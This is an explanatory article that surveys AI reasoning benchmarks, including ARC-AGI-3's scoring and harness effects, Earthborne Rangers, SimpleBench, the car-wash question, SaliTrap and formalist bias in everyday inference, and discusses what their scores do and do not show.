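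### Block-stacking under false names

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 planning problems that involved rearranging stacks of three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, solved 97.8%.

They then disguised the same problems by changing the words. Picking up a block became "attack", stacking it became "overcome", and a block sitting on another was said to "crave" it. Renaming makes no difference to a planning program, since the preconditions and effects stay the same, but the models did much worse. No ordinary model reached 5%, and o1-preview fell to 52.8%, or 37.3% when random strings replaced the words.

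The models had evidently relied on what they had read about blocks as well as on the stated rules. People would probably also slow down if they had to remember which objects crave which, so the drop does not prove that o1-preview was only reciting what it had read. Its other weaknesses are harder to excuse. It solved only about 24% of ordinary block problems that needed at least 20 steps, and it usually failed to notice when a problem had no solution.

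Those results are out of date. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared three later models with LAMA, an established planning program, on tasks from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA. All three models still did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the tasks, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies.

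### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Block-stacking problems come with all their rules stated, but in the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, the solver has to work out the rule. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed shape with red. The solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

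The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the latest version of the benchmark, reports that people need about 30 seconds for a task in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for one in ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and its tasks often combine several rules. In December 2024, Chollet said that models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, and that OpenAI's o3 had just scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing power (quoted in Willison, 2024).

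ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for less than two years. In the foundation's 2025 competition, which limits entrants' hardware and gives them no internet access, the winner scored 24%. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

Scores on these puzzles may partly reflect training on similar ones. The tasks are easy to check, so a company can have a model invent millions of them, solve them, and train on the successful solutions. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. During a test, Gemini 3 wrote that the number 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta, which is the usual colour code for ARC-AGI, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. Such training is not cheating, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that a model can cope with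 the unfamiliar.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five different keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. Random key presses sometimes solve the first level, but the designers checked that a million random moves would not solve the later ones.

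The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work out both before the task becomes an ordinary planning problem. For example, a key might move a small square one cell to the left unless a dark line is in the way. After a few presses, the player has learned the action's effect and precondition, which a block-stacking problem would state in writing. The player also has to guess what completes the level, perhaps by noticing that an outline elsewhere has the same shape as the square.

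The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make them unlike existing games. They rely on knowledge that the foundation considers basic to everyone, such as that objects persist, fall and bounce. The foundation also argues that private test games should differ in kind from the published ones, so that training on imitations of the published games will help less.

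Models' notes during play show how exploring turns into planning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes one of the model's notes, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Astra invented this notation after working out what the controls did.

### Scoring by the number of moves

The score depends on how many moves a model needs, compared with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is *h* moves and the model takes *a*, then

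$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right).$$

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by dividing the human baseline's number of moves by the model's and squaring the result, which is meant to make blind trial and error worthless. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the standard example, in which the human baseline is 10 moves. A model that takes 100 moves scores (10/100)², or 1%, rather than 10%. A model that takes 20 moves scores 25%, and one that takes 12 scores 69%. Later levels count for more.

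The scoring rule was stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of about ten first-time players and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the baseline would become the median player and that the limit for a level would rise to 115%. One reason was that luck could affect the result, because in at least one level an early blind choice could rule out the shortest route. The other was that a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still could not reach 100%. The new limit lets a very good level make up for a poor one, so a score of 100% doesn't strictly mean that a model matched the median on every level, although ARC Prize says it does.

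Two criticisms of the method still apply after these changes. A low score doesn't distinguish a model that never solved a level from one that solved it slowly, since completing a whole game in twice the baseline number of moves earns only 25%. The method also counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for as long as its operator will pay. ARC Prize's test runs of Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

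### How well people do

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one, usually out of about ten who tried. The 458 testers were members of the public in San Francisco. They had no training and got one attempt at each game.

The average tester fell well short of "100%". In ARC Prize's published results for the 25 games that anyone can play online, testers completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 12 finished the game labelled sp80. OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

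These figures probably understate what people can do, because testers tried about nine games in 90 minutes, or about ten minutes each, while the designers allow up to about 20 minutes per game. The baseline, however, overstates typical human performance, because it is the median number of moves among only the players who completed a level. On the last level of sp80, it is the midpoint between the move counts of the only two people who got that far. Matching the baseline therefore means playing as efficiently as a typical successful player, who on hard levels is well above average.

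### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

ARC Prize tests models with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the provider adapter lets a model use the memory features that its own developer built for it. These are the main scores on the official leaderboard:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
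| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Gemini's 0.37% was the best score at launch. The December figures are from ARC Prize's 4 December results, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In the competition for systems that run offline on limited hardware, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

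With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once the best models understand how a game works, they usually carry out a solution about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

### What the harness supplies

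OpenAI investigated the standard harness in July because Sol's score of 7.8% seemed far too low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only a record of the moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A picture of the board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell about 42 pictures fit, and some games run to hundreds of moves.

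OpenAI changed two settings, both available to any paying developer. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarized the history when it became too long instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The provider adapter that ARC Prize later used for Astra provides both features.

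Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all reasoning settings, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Since a model set to "none" should have little private reasoning to carry over, the compacted history may account for most of the improvement.

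*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline competition system, built on an open Qwen model, that tests its guesses in short runs of moves. The system saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files so that they aren't lost when the conversation grows too long. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to a combination of many design choices, including the files.

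### Is the score about the model or the setup?

Constantin's article also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many people did when Astra came out. Astra's score was obtained with the adapter, and Sol's with the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in under two months.

The article's title overstates the harness's role, though, because the high scores needed both a stronger model and a working memory. If the harness alone had produced Astra's score, Sol should have come close to 100% with equivalent settings, and it reached only 38.3%. That figure is for the public games, but they seem to be easier for Sol, which did better on them with the standard harness.

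ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all companies alike and that a truly general system should cope with a plain interface. Chollet had earlier argued that ordinary people need no special help with the games. But the people in the study remembered what they had been thinking a moment before, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move has a disadvantage they did not. The adapter is therefore fairer for comparisons with people, although outsiders cannot read the reasoning it carries over. The Decoder reported that Chollet has since accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as ARC Prize states the settings and the cost.

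Help designed for particular games may not carry over to others. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had hand-crafted a harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Models that try to improve harnesses face the same problem. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) describes a study in which models' changes raised scores on the games used for development. On other ARC-AGI-3 games, the average gain was 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4, so there may have been no gain.

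The choice of harness can also change the ranking. Among the December results, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points with the standard harness but by only 2.5 with the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 beats both with the standard harness. The standard score seems to depend heavily on how well a model decides what to write down, a useful skill but a different one from working out a game's rules.

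ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence than it seemed in July that mathematics scores reveal little about other reasoning. Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet on the public games it scored 35 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Changing the two settings removed 25 points of that gap. The remaining ten still suggest that a model can be outstanding at mathematics and below average at learning a strange game, but the weakness was much smaller than the official score implied, and a newer model had overcome it by September.

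### Earthborne Rangers: learning over many hours

Epoch AI chose *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness, to test whether models improve with long practice. One playthrough of the part it uses takes an experienced person two to four hours, while an ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person minutes. Models get the rulebook but have to discover which 21 objectives earn points. In the current method, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays ten times, takes notes as it goes, and is scored on the better of its last two playthroughs.

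In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives.

Much of the trouble came from a mechanic called fatigue. The player's deck of 24 cards is also a clock: hostile creatures and obstacles remove cards from it, and the day ends when it runs out. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple rule, in which each round uses up one card plus the fatigue *f*:

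$$\text{rounds per day} \approx \frac{24}{1 + f}$$

An expert takes 0.6 fatigue a round and gets 15 rounds, while a random player takes 3.5 and gets 5.3. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, about half as many as the expert has for pursuing objectives. They often rushed towards an objective before dealing with nearby threats. They also kept choosing similar decks, although eight of the ten playthroughs in the shorter runs were for experimenting and the best deck may be worth twice as much as the worst.

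Within three months, GPT-6 Astra had found a card that lets a player bypass much of the fatigue and travel, and it got perfect scores on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI then banned the card. The best human player had used it too, and finding such a card is arguably what learning a game consists of. But once a model has found the card, its score no longer shows whether it can handle the rest of the game. Even without the card, the best models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best human player.

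A high score doesn't show that practice helped, since a model might start out better. Epoch AI therefore compares a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result when it gets only two and must score immediately. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports substantial gains for Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison with people is approximate because Epoch AI calculates human gains differently, subtracting the score on the first two playthroughs from the score on the last two. The human players also knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, which may make their gains look larger.

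Memory settings also affect these scores. In August, Epoch AI compared two limits on how much text a model could accumulate before the software summarized it. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The test has 21 objectives, so each change amounts to two or three objectives. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark at Epoch AI's request, praised it as a game but concluded that its memory setup made it harder for models to learn. Epoch AI largely agrees, but has kept most of the setup because it wants to measure how well models organize their own notes.

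## Everyday reasoning: common sense and ordinary inference

In daily life, people leave a lot unsaid because they expect others to know it or work it out. "Everyday reasoning" can therefore mean knowing how ordinary situations work, for example that ice melts in a hot pan, or drawing the conclusions that people accept in conversation. If a host says "You may have cake or fruit", guests conclude that they may have cake, although standard formal logic doesn't allow that step. A model could be good at one kind of reasoning and bad at the other, so the two need separate tests.

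### The older multiple-choice tests

Researchers built several large tests of common sense around 2019. CommonsenseQA, the source of the earlier question about filling a cup on a river, has about 12,000 questions. PIQA has about 21,000 questions on practical tasks, in which the model is given a goal and picks the most plausible way to achieve it from the options listed. WinoGrande has about 44,000 questions about what a word refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. Grammatically, "it" could also mean the suitcase, so the solver has to know that large things don't fit into small ones.

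Leelawat and Griffin point out that these tests no longer separate the best models, whose scores have reached or passed human scores. They also note that some commonsense questions have more than one plausible answer. Once models get nearly all the clear questions right, their ranking depends largely on how often they happen to agree with the answer key on the ambiguous ones. Some newer tests therefore use questions that people find easy but models still get wrong.

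### SimpleBench

SimpleBench has 213 questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording, each with six options. For example, a cook might drop ice cubes into a frying pan every minute while an egg fries, and the solver has to say how many whole cubes are left. The answer is none, because the cubes melt, although the question includes numbers that suggest a calculation. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, each model is prompted to pick the most realistic answer and answers every question five times, and its score is the average.

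| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

Random guessing would score 16.7%, and the human average is 83.7%. The September figures come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's record of the leaderboard. The human average comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, chance alone could move that average by about five points either way, so the best models are level with people on this test rather than clearly ahead.

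High scores in competition mathematics did not guarantee high scores in everyday reasoning. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* reports that GPT-4o scored 13.4% on AIME 2024 and OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3%. On SimpleBench, o3-mini scored 22.8%, only five points more than GPT-4o. Long reasoning made little difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 44.9% without it and 46.4% with it. But larger reasoning models did much better than o3-mini, with o3 reaching 53.1%.

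The SimpleBench paper suggests that GPT-4o did badly because OpenAI had optimized it for uses such as mathematics and coding, to the detriment of broader reasoning. GPT-4o's poor AIME score makes that explanation hard to believe, at least for mathematics.

### Walking to the car wash

In early 2026, the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash spread online. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times, with the car wash 50 metres away. Five models correctly answered "drive" every time, 33 never did, and the other 15 varied. The reason for walking in most of the wrong answers was that it saves fuel over such a short distance.

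Wunderlich's company, Opper, also had 10,000 people answer, and only 71.5% of them chose to drive. They had two buttons and no context, so some were probably not paying attention. Even so, test makers can't assume that everyone gets an "obvious" question right. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* similarly argues that researchers had overestimated people's performance on language tests and underestimated models'.

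One question is also a poor way to rank models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" in a preliminary run, but the explanation it gave was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) looks at the probabilities behind the answers. For each of seven models, the researchers computed

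$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. On a car wash 100 metres away, six models had average scores between +2.2 and +13.8. A score of 2.2 makes "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive". The researchers then varied the distance and compared the results with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that understood that the car has to be there would choose to drive at any distance. But for all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way as for the coffee shop, only from a lower starting point. The models treated the need for the car as one consideration to weigh against the short distance, when it should have settled the matter.

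The right prompt can prevent most of these errors. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave the correct answer, to drive, in 20 attempts when given only the question. When Jo told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. Telling the model about the car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%.

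The fix is fragile, however. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with the same four-part instruction alone. When the researchers put the instruction inside a long prompt like those companies use in their products, the score fell to between 0% and 30%. The model evidently had the knowledge it needed, but the rest of the prompt affected whether it used it.

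### Whether such failures matter

Epoch AI doubts that such mistakes matter much in practice. It compares them to human cognitive biases and thinks they are getting harder to find. One of its remaining examples is a GSM8K problem that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets wrong, but people get it wrong too. Rising SimpleBench scores support the view that the mistakes are becoming rarer.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that are impossible for an everyday reason, which is hidden among numbers and practical details. For example, someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, light a lighter 50 metres under water, prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. A model succeeds if it points out the problem and doesn't carry out the task.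 Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, succeeding on 54.8% of the requests. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%.

These scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected the questions to cause failures. They had a strong reasoning model try each draft, kept the natural-sounding drafts it got wrong, and rewrote the ones it got right to hide the trap better. They also kept up to five versions of the same scenario. Still, they collected more than a thousand such questions, so the failures are not hard to find with an automated search.

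SaliTrap also casts some doubt on Epoch AI's guess that models will catch their own mistakes during larger tasks, because models that recognize a mistake don't always correct it. GLM-5.1 recognized the problem but went along with the request on 44.0% of the questions, compared with 13.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.1 refused on only 27.1%. When Wu and colleagues later asked about the relevant facts without the misleading task, the models often answered correctly.

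SaliTrap tests single replies, so it doesn't measure how often models recover during a long project, where they can see that a plan has failed and try something else. Wang (2026), in *The Unreasonable Benchmark*, argues that very hard tests such as Humanity's Last Exam reveal little about reliability in routine situations. That is a good reason to keep testing easy tasks, preferably ones drawn from real use rather than chosen for their traps.

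### Inferences people accept in conversation

All the tests described so far depend on knowing facts about the world. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary inference instead. They took ten patterns of inference from logic, philosophy and linguistics and labelled each one for everyday acceptability (whether people generally accept it in ordinary conversation) and formal validity (whether standard logic allows it).

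The test has 20 English examples of each pattern, 200 in all. Gemini 3 Flash wrote candidates based on a few samples, and annotators with expertise in logic chose the best. Models had to say whether the conclusion follows by answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The last two columns of the table below give the percentage of answers that matched the everyday label. The ordinary models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to.

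| Inference | Everyday | Formal | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining, and rain wets the ground, so the ground is wet | Yes | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| The ground is dry, and rain wets the ground, so it isn't raining | Yes | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| 2 + 2 isn't 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | No | Yes | 1.3 | 40.0 |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | No | Yes | 12.5 | 50.0 |
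| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Yes | No | 36.3 | 80.0 |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | Yes | No | 58.8 | 96.7 |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | Yes | No | 16.3 | 38.3 |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Yes | No | 2.5 | 41.7 |
| It is raining, so it is raining and cold | No | No | 100 | 88.3 |
| It must be raining or snowing, so it must be raining | No | No | 100 | 90.0 |

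The cake example shows how the two standards can give different answers. In the standard logic of permission, "you may do A" means that A happens in at least one permitted situation. Suppose the host allows fruit but not cake. The premise "you may have cake or fruit" is then true, because the guest has fruit in some permitted situation. The conclusion "you may have cake" is false, because no permitted situation includes cake. Since the premise can be true while the conclusion is false, the inference is invalid. In conversation, however, a host who had ruled out cake would not say "cake or fruit", so the guests rightly take both to be available. Linguists call this free choice permission, and they still disagree about how to explain it.

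The reasoning models were right every time when the two labels agreed, and they usually followed formal logic when the labels differed. On the cake pattern, the ordinary models matched the everyday label 95% of the time when they answered immediately and 80% when they wrote out their reasoning. But writing out the reasoning doesn't always make a model more likely to follow formal logic. On the inference about telling the truth or lying, it raised the ordinary models' score from 3.3% to 50%.

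### Formalist bias

To measure which standard a model prefers, Ozeki and colleagues use only the 120 examples on which the labels differ, a set they call *G*. For each example, *f* is the formal label, *e* is the everyday label, and *ŷ* is the model's answer. The formalist bias is

$$\text{FB} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G}\left(\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = f_i] - \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = e_i]\right),$$

where **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A model that always follows formal logic gets +1, and one that always follows everyday usage gets −1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched the formal label on 83.9% of these examples and the everyday label on 8.9%, so its bias is +0.75.

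Ozeki and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt. In one version they told the model to use strict formal logic, in another to consider what people would naturally infer, and in a third to decide which standard suited the example.

| Model | Type | No instruction | Everyday | Formal | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Reasoning | +0.75 | −0.01 | +0.97 | +0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning | +0.62 | −0.04 | +0.99 | +0.60 |
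| Qwen3 Thinking | Reasoning | +0.45 | −0.52 | +0.99 | +0.22 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | Reasoning | +0.36 | −0.50 | +0.86 | −0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct | Ordinary | −0.12 | −0.37 | +0.84 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | Ordinary | −0.27 | −0.65 | +0.95 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 | −0.30 |

The two Qwen3 models share a base model, as do the two OLMo models, so these pairs give the fairest comparison. Without an added instruction, Qwen3 Thinking gave the everyday answer on 27.5% of the examples and Qwen3 Instruct on 59.2%. For OLMo, the figures were 30.6% and 46.1%. But developers change many things when they turn a base model into a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't show that training on mathematics caused the difference.

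Ozeki and colleagues conclude that instructions give only limited control, because models were much easier to push towards formal logic than towards everyday usage. But the everyday instruction had a large effect on two of the reasoning models. It raised Qwen3 Thinking's share of everyday answers from 27.5% to 75.6%, and OLMo Think's from 30.6% to 74.7%, above OLMo Instruct's 64.2% with the same instruction. OLMo Think also switched to mostly everyday answers when left to choose the standard. These two models could often make the everyday inference but had treated the question as an exercise in logic. The evidence of a real weakness is stronger for the gpt-oss models, which gave the everyday answer only about half the time even when told to.

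### Whether following formal logic is a mistake

In the basic prompt, the model must judge whether "statement B follows from statement A". This is the wording of a logic textbook, and the prompt doesn't specify everyday usage as the standard, so a student who answered by formal logic would have a good case for full marks. The results therefore show how reasoning models interpret an ambiguous question, not how well they understand people. A better test would place the sentence in a conversation, for example by having a guest ask the model whether the host's remark means that cake is allowed.

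The everyday labels are also open to question because they come from the research literature and specialists' judgment. Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to check the labels against ordinary people's answers on a large scale. The label for the cake example is hard to dispute, but the one for the train is less certain. Someone who hears "You may take the train" will often assume that they don't have to, but the speaker could add "in fact, you must" without contradiction. "Undetermined" is therefore a reasonable answer, but it doesn't count as matching the everyday label. Even the ordinary models matched that label only 38.3% of the time.

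Finally, all seven models are open ones with at most 120 billion parameters, and the two gpt-oss models ran at medium reasoning effort. Leading closed models may behave differently. (The paper gives Qwen3 Thinking's size as 80 billion parameters in some places and 30 billion in others. The smaller figure is more likely, since it matches the model's partner.)

### Where reasoning models gained most and least

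*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* covers a wider range of reasoning. Each of its 23 tasks is a harder replacement for one in an older benchmark, on which the best models had scored above 90%. Its main score is a harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven performance. For scores of 90% and 10% on two tasks, the ordinary average is 50%, but the harmonic mean is 18%. This partly explains the large gap reported earlier between the best general-purpose model (9.8%) and the best reasoning model (44.8%). By the ordinary average over all questions, the best scores for the two types of model were 23.9% and 54.2%. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had a harmonic mean of 6.8% because it scored zero on two tasks.

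The scores on individual tasks are more informative. The table compares the February 2025 scores of GPT-4o and o3-mini on the four tasks where o3-mini's lead was largest and the five where it was smallest or negative.

| Task | GPT-4o (%) | o3-mini (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a very long list | 6.5 | 90.0 | +83.5 |
| Finding meeting times in several calendars | 0.0 | 68.5 | +68.5 |
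| Arithmetic with newly defined operations | 5.5 | 73.0 | +67.5 |
| Repairing a damaged table and calculating from it | 0.5 | 59.5 | +59.0 |
| Answering questions about sport | 25.0 | 26.5 | +1.5 |
| Working out the rules of an unfamiliar language | 15.5 | 17.0 | +1.5 |
| Judging causes | 54.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Choosing the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0 | 16.0 | −7.0 |
| Recognizing sarcasm | 38.5 | 24.0 | −14.5 |

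The benchmark paper concludes that reasoning models improve most on formal problems and make little progress on "softer" skills such as common sense, humour and causal judgment. Most of the results fit this conclusion. On a pronoun task similar to WinoGrande but harder, o3-mini gained 6.6 points, which could be due to chance on a test of 120 questions. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4o on the caption and sarcasm tasks. The language task is an exception because it requires finding rules in examples and applying them, which is not a soft skill.

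GPT-4o and o3-mini are also different models. The highest achievable score on humour or sarcasm is unclear, because people disagree about which caption is funniest and whether a remark is sarcastic. The tasks with the largest gains have exact answers and long inputs, and GPT-4o had solved hardly any of them.

The pattern may also be specific to early reasoning models. On SimpleBench, o3-mini was barely better than GPT-4o in early 2025, but later models have caught up with people. The 2025 scores can't show whether they have also caught up on humour and sarcasm.

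### A detective game

Leelawat and Griffin's benchmark also uses ordinary language and general knowledge, but reasoning models did well on it. It is based on *Watson & Holmes*, a board game in which players compete to solve a mystery. In the adapted version, a single player reads an introduction, then visits about 15 locations in any order and reads new evidence at each. The player answers the case's questions after the introduction and after every visit, so the scores show how quickly the player works out the solution. An automatic grader, which Leelawat and Griffin checked against human graders, marks the free-text answers on a four-point scale. The publisher sells the cases only in print, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

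Five computer science students played the same 11 cases, with 37 questions in all. They were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and the best player on each case got double pay. Over nine months of 2025, the performance of new models rose from the lowest quarter of the human range to about the top 5%. Roughly half of the improvement came gradually with successive releases, and the rest came in a jump with reasoning models, which were particularly good at generalizing from scant evidence early in a case.

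The top 5% figure must be a statistical estimate, because the group had only five people, and it describes motivated students, not the general public. The size of the jump is also uncertain, partly because Leelawat and Griffin class DeepSeek V3, an ordinary language model, as a reasoning model. The rules also differed slightly, since students could keep notes and look back at their earlier answers, while models received all the evidence again at each step without their previous answers.

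Models did worse relative to people on the longer cases, which run to about 4,000 words. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, and later models may not have this weakness.

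## Intuitive reasoning: easy tasks and fast answers

Most people see the answer to the car wash question at once. How easy a question is and how quickly people answer it are separate matters. Psychologists have mostly studied quick answers, and their work helps explain why some reflect expertise and others are wrong.

### Fast and slow thinking

Many psychologists divide thinking into two kinds. System 1 is automatic and nearly effortless, as when you hear a friend on the phone and know they are tired. System 2 is deliberate and takes attention, as when you multiply 17 by 24. People can also use it to check System 1's answers, but they often don't.

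The standard example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars, then

$$b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, \quad \text{so } 2b = 0.10 \text{ and } b = 0.05.$$

The ball costs 5 cents. The algebra is easy, yet *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that about half of students at universities such as MIT and Harvard get the problem wrong, as do about 90% at some less selective ones.

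### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein approached intuitive judgment from opposing perspectives. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they foresaw no problem. Kahneman, as a young army psychologist, had remained confident in his judgments of officer candidates even when results from the training school showed that those judgments were almost worthless.

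Kahneman and Klein agree that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has learned. By one estimate, a chess master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. They trust such judgments only when cues in the environment reliably go with certain outcomes and the expert has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback.

Experienced nurses in neonatal units meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. Someone who picks stocks by instinct fails the first condition, because a stock's current price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. Poker meets that condition despite the luck involved, because good bets make money over many hands. In all these cases, confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

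Neither condition depends on what an intuition feels like, so both make sense for a machine.

### Why easy tasks need not be intuitive for a model

People find a task easy when they have had long practice with its patterns, often through seeing, moving and dealing with other people. Language models are trained mainly on text, so they have learned different patterns.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three psychological tests for models. In one, players search for tokens hidden in boxes and lose points for reopening boxes they should know are empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. Models always had the full record of moves, but several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers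 supplemented the picture with a text description that added no new information.

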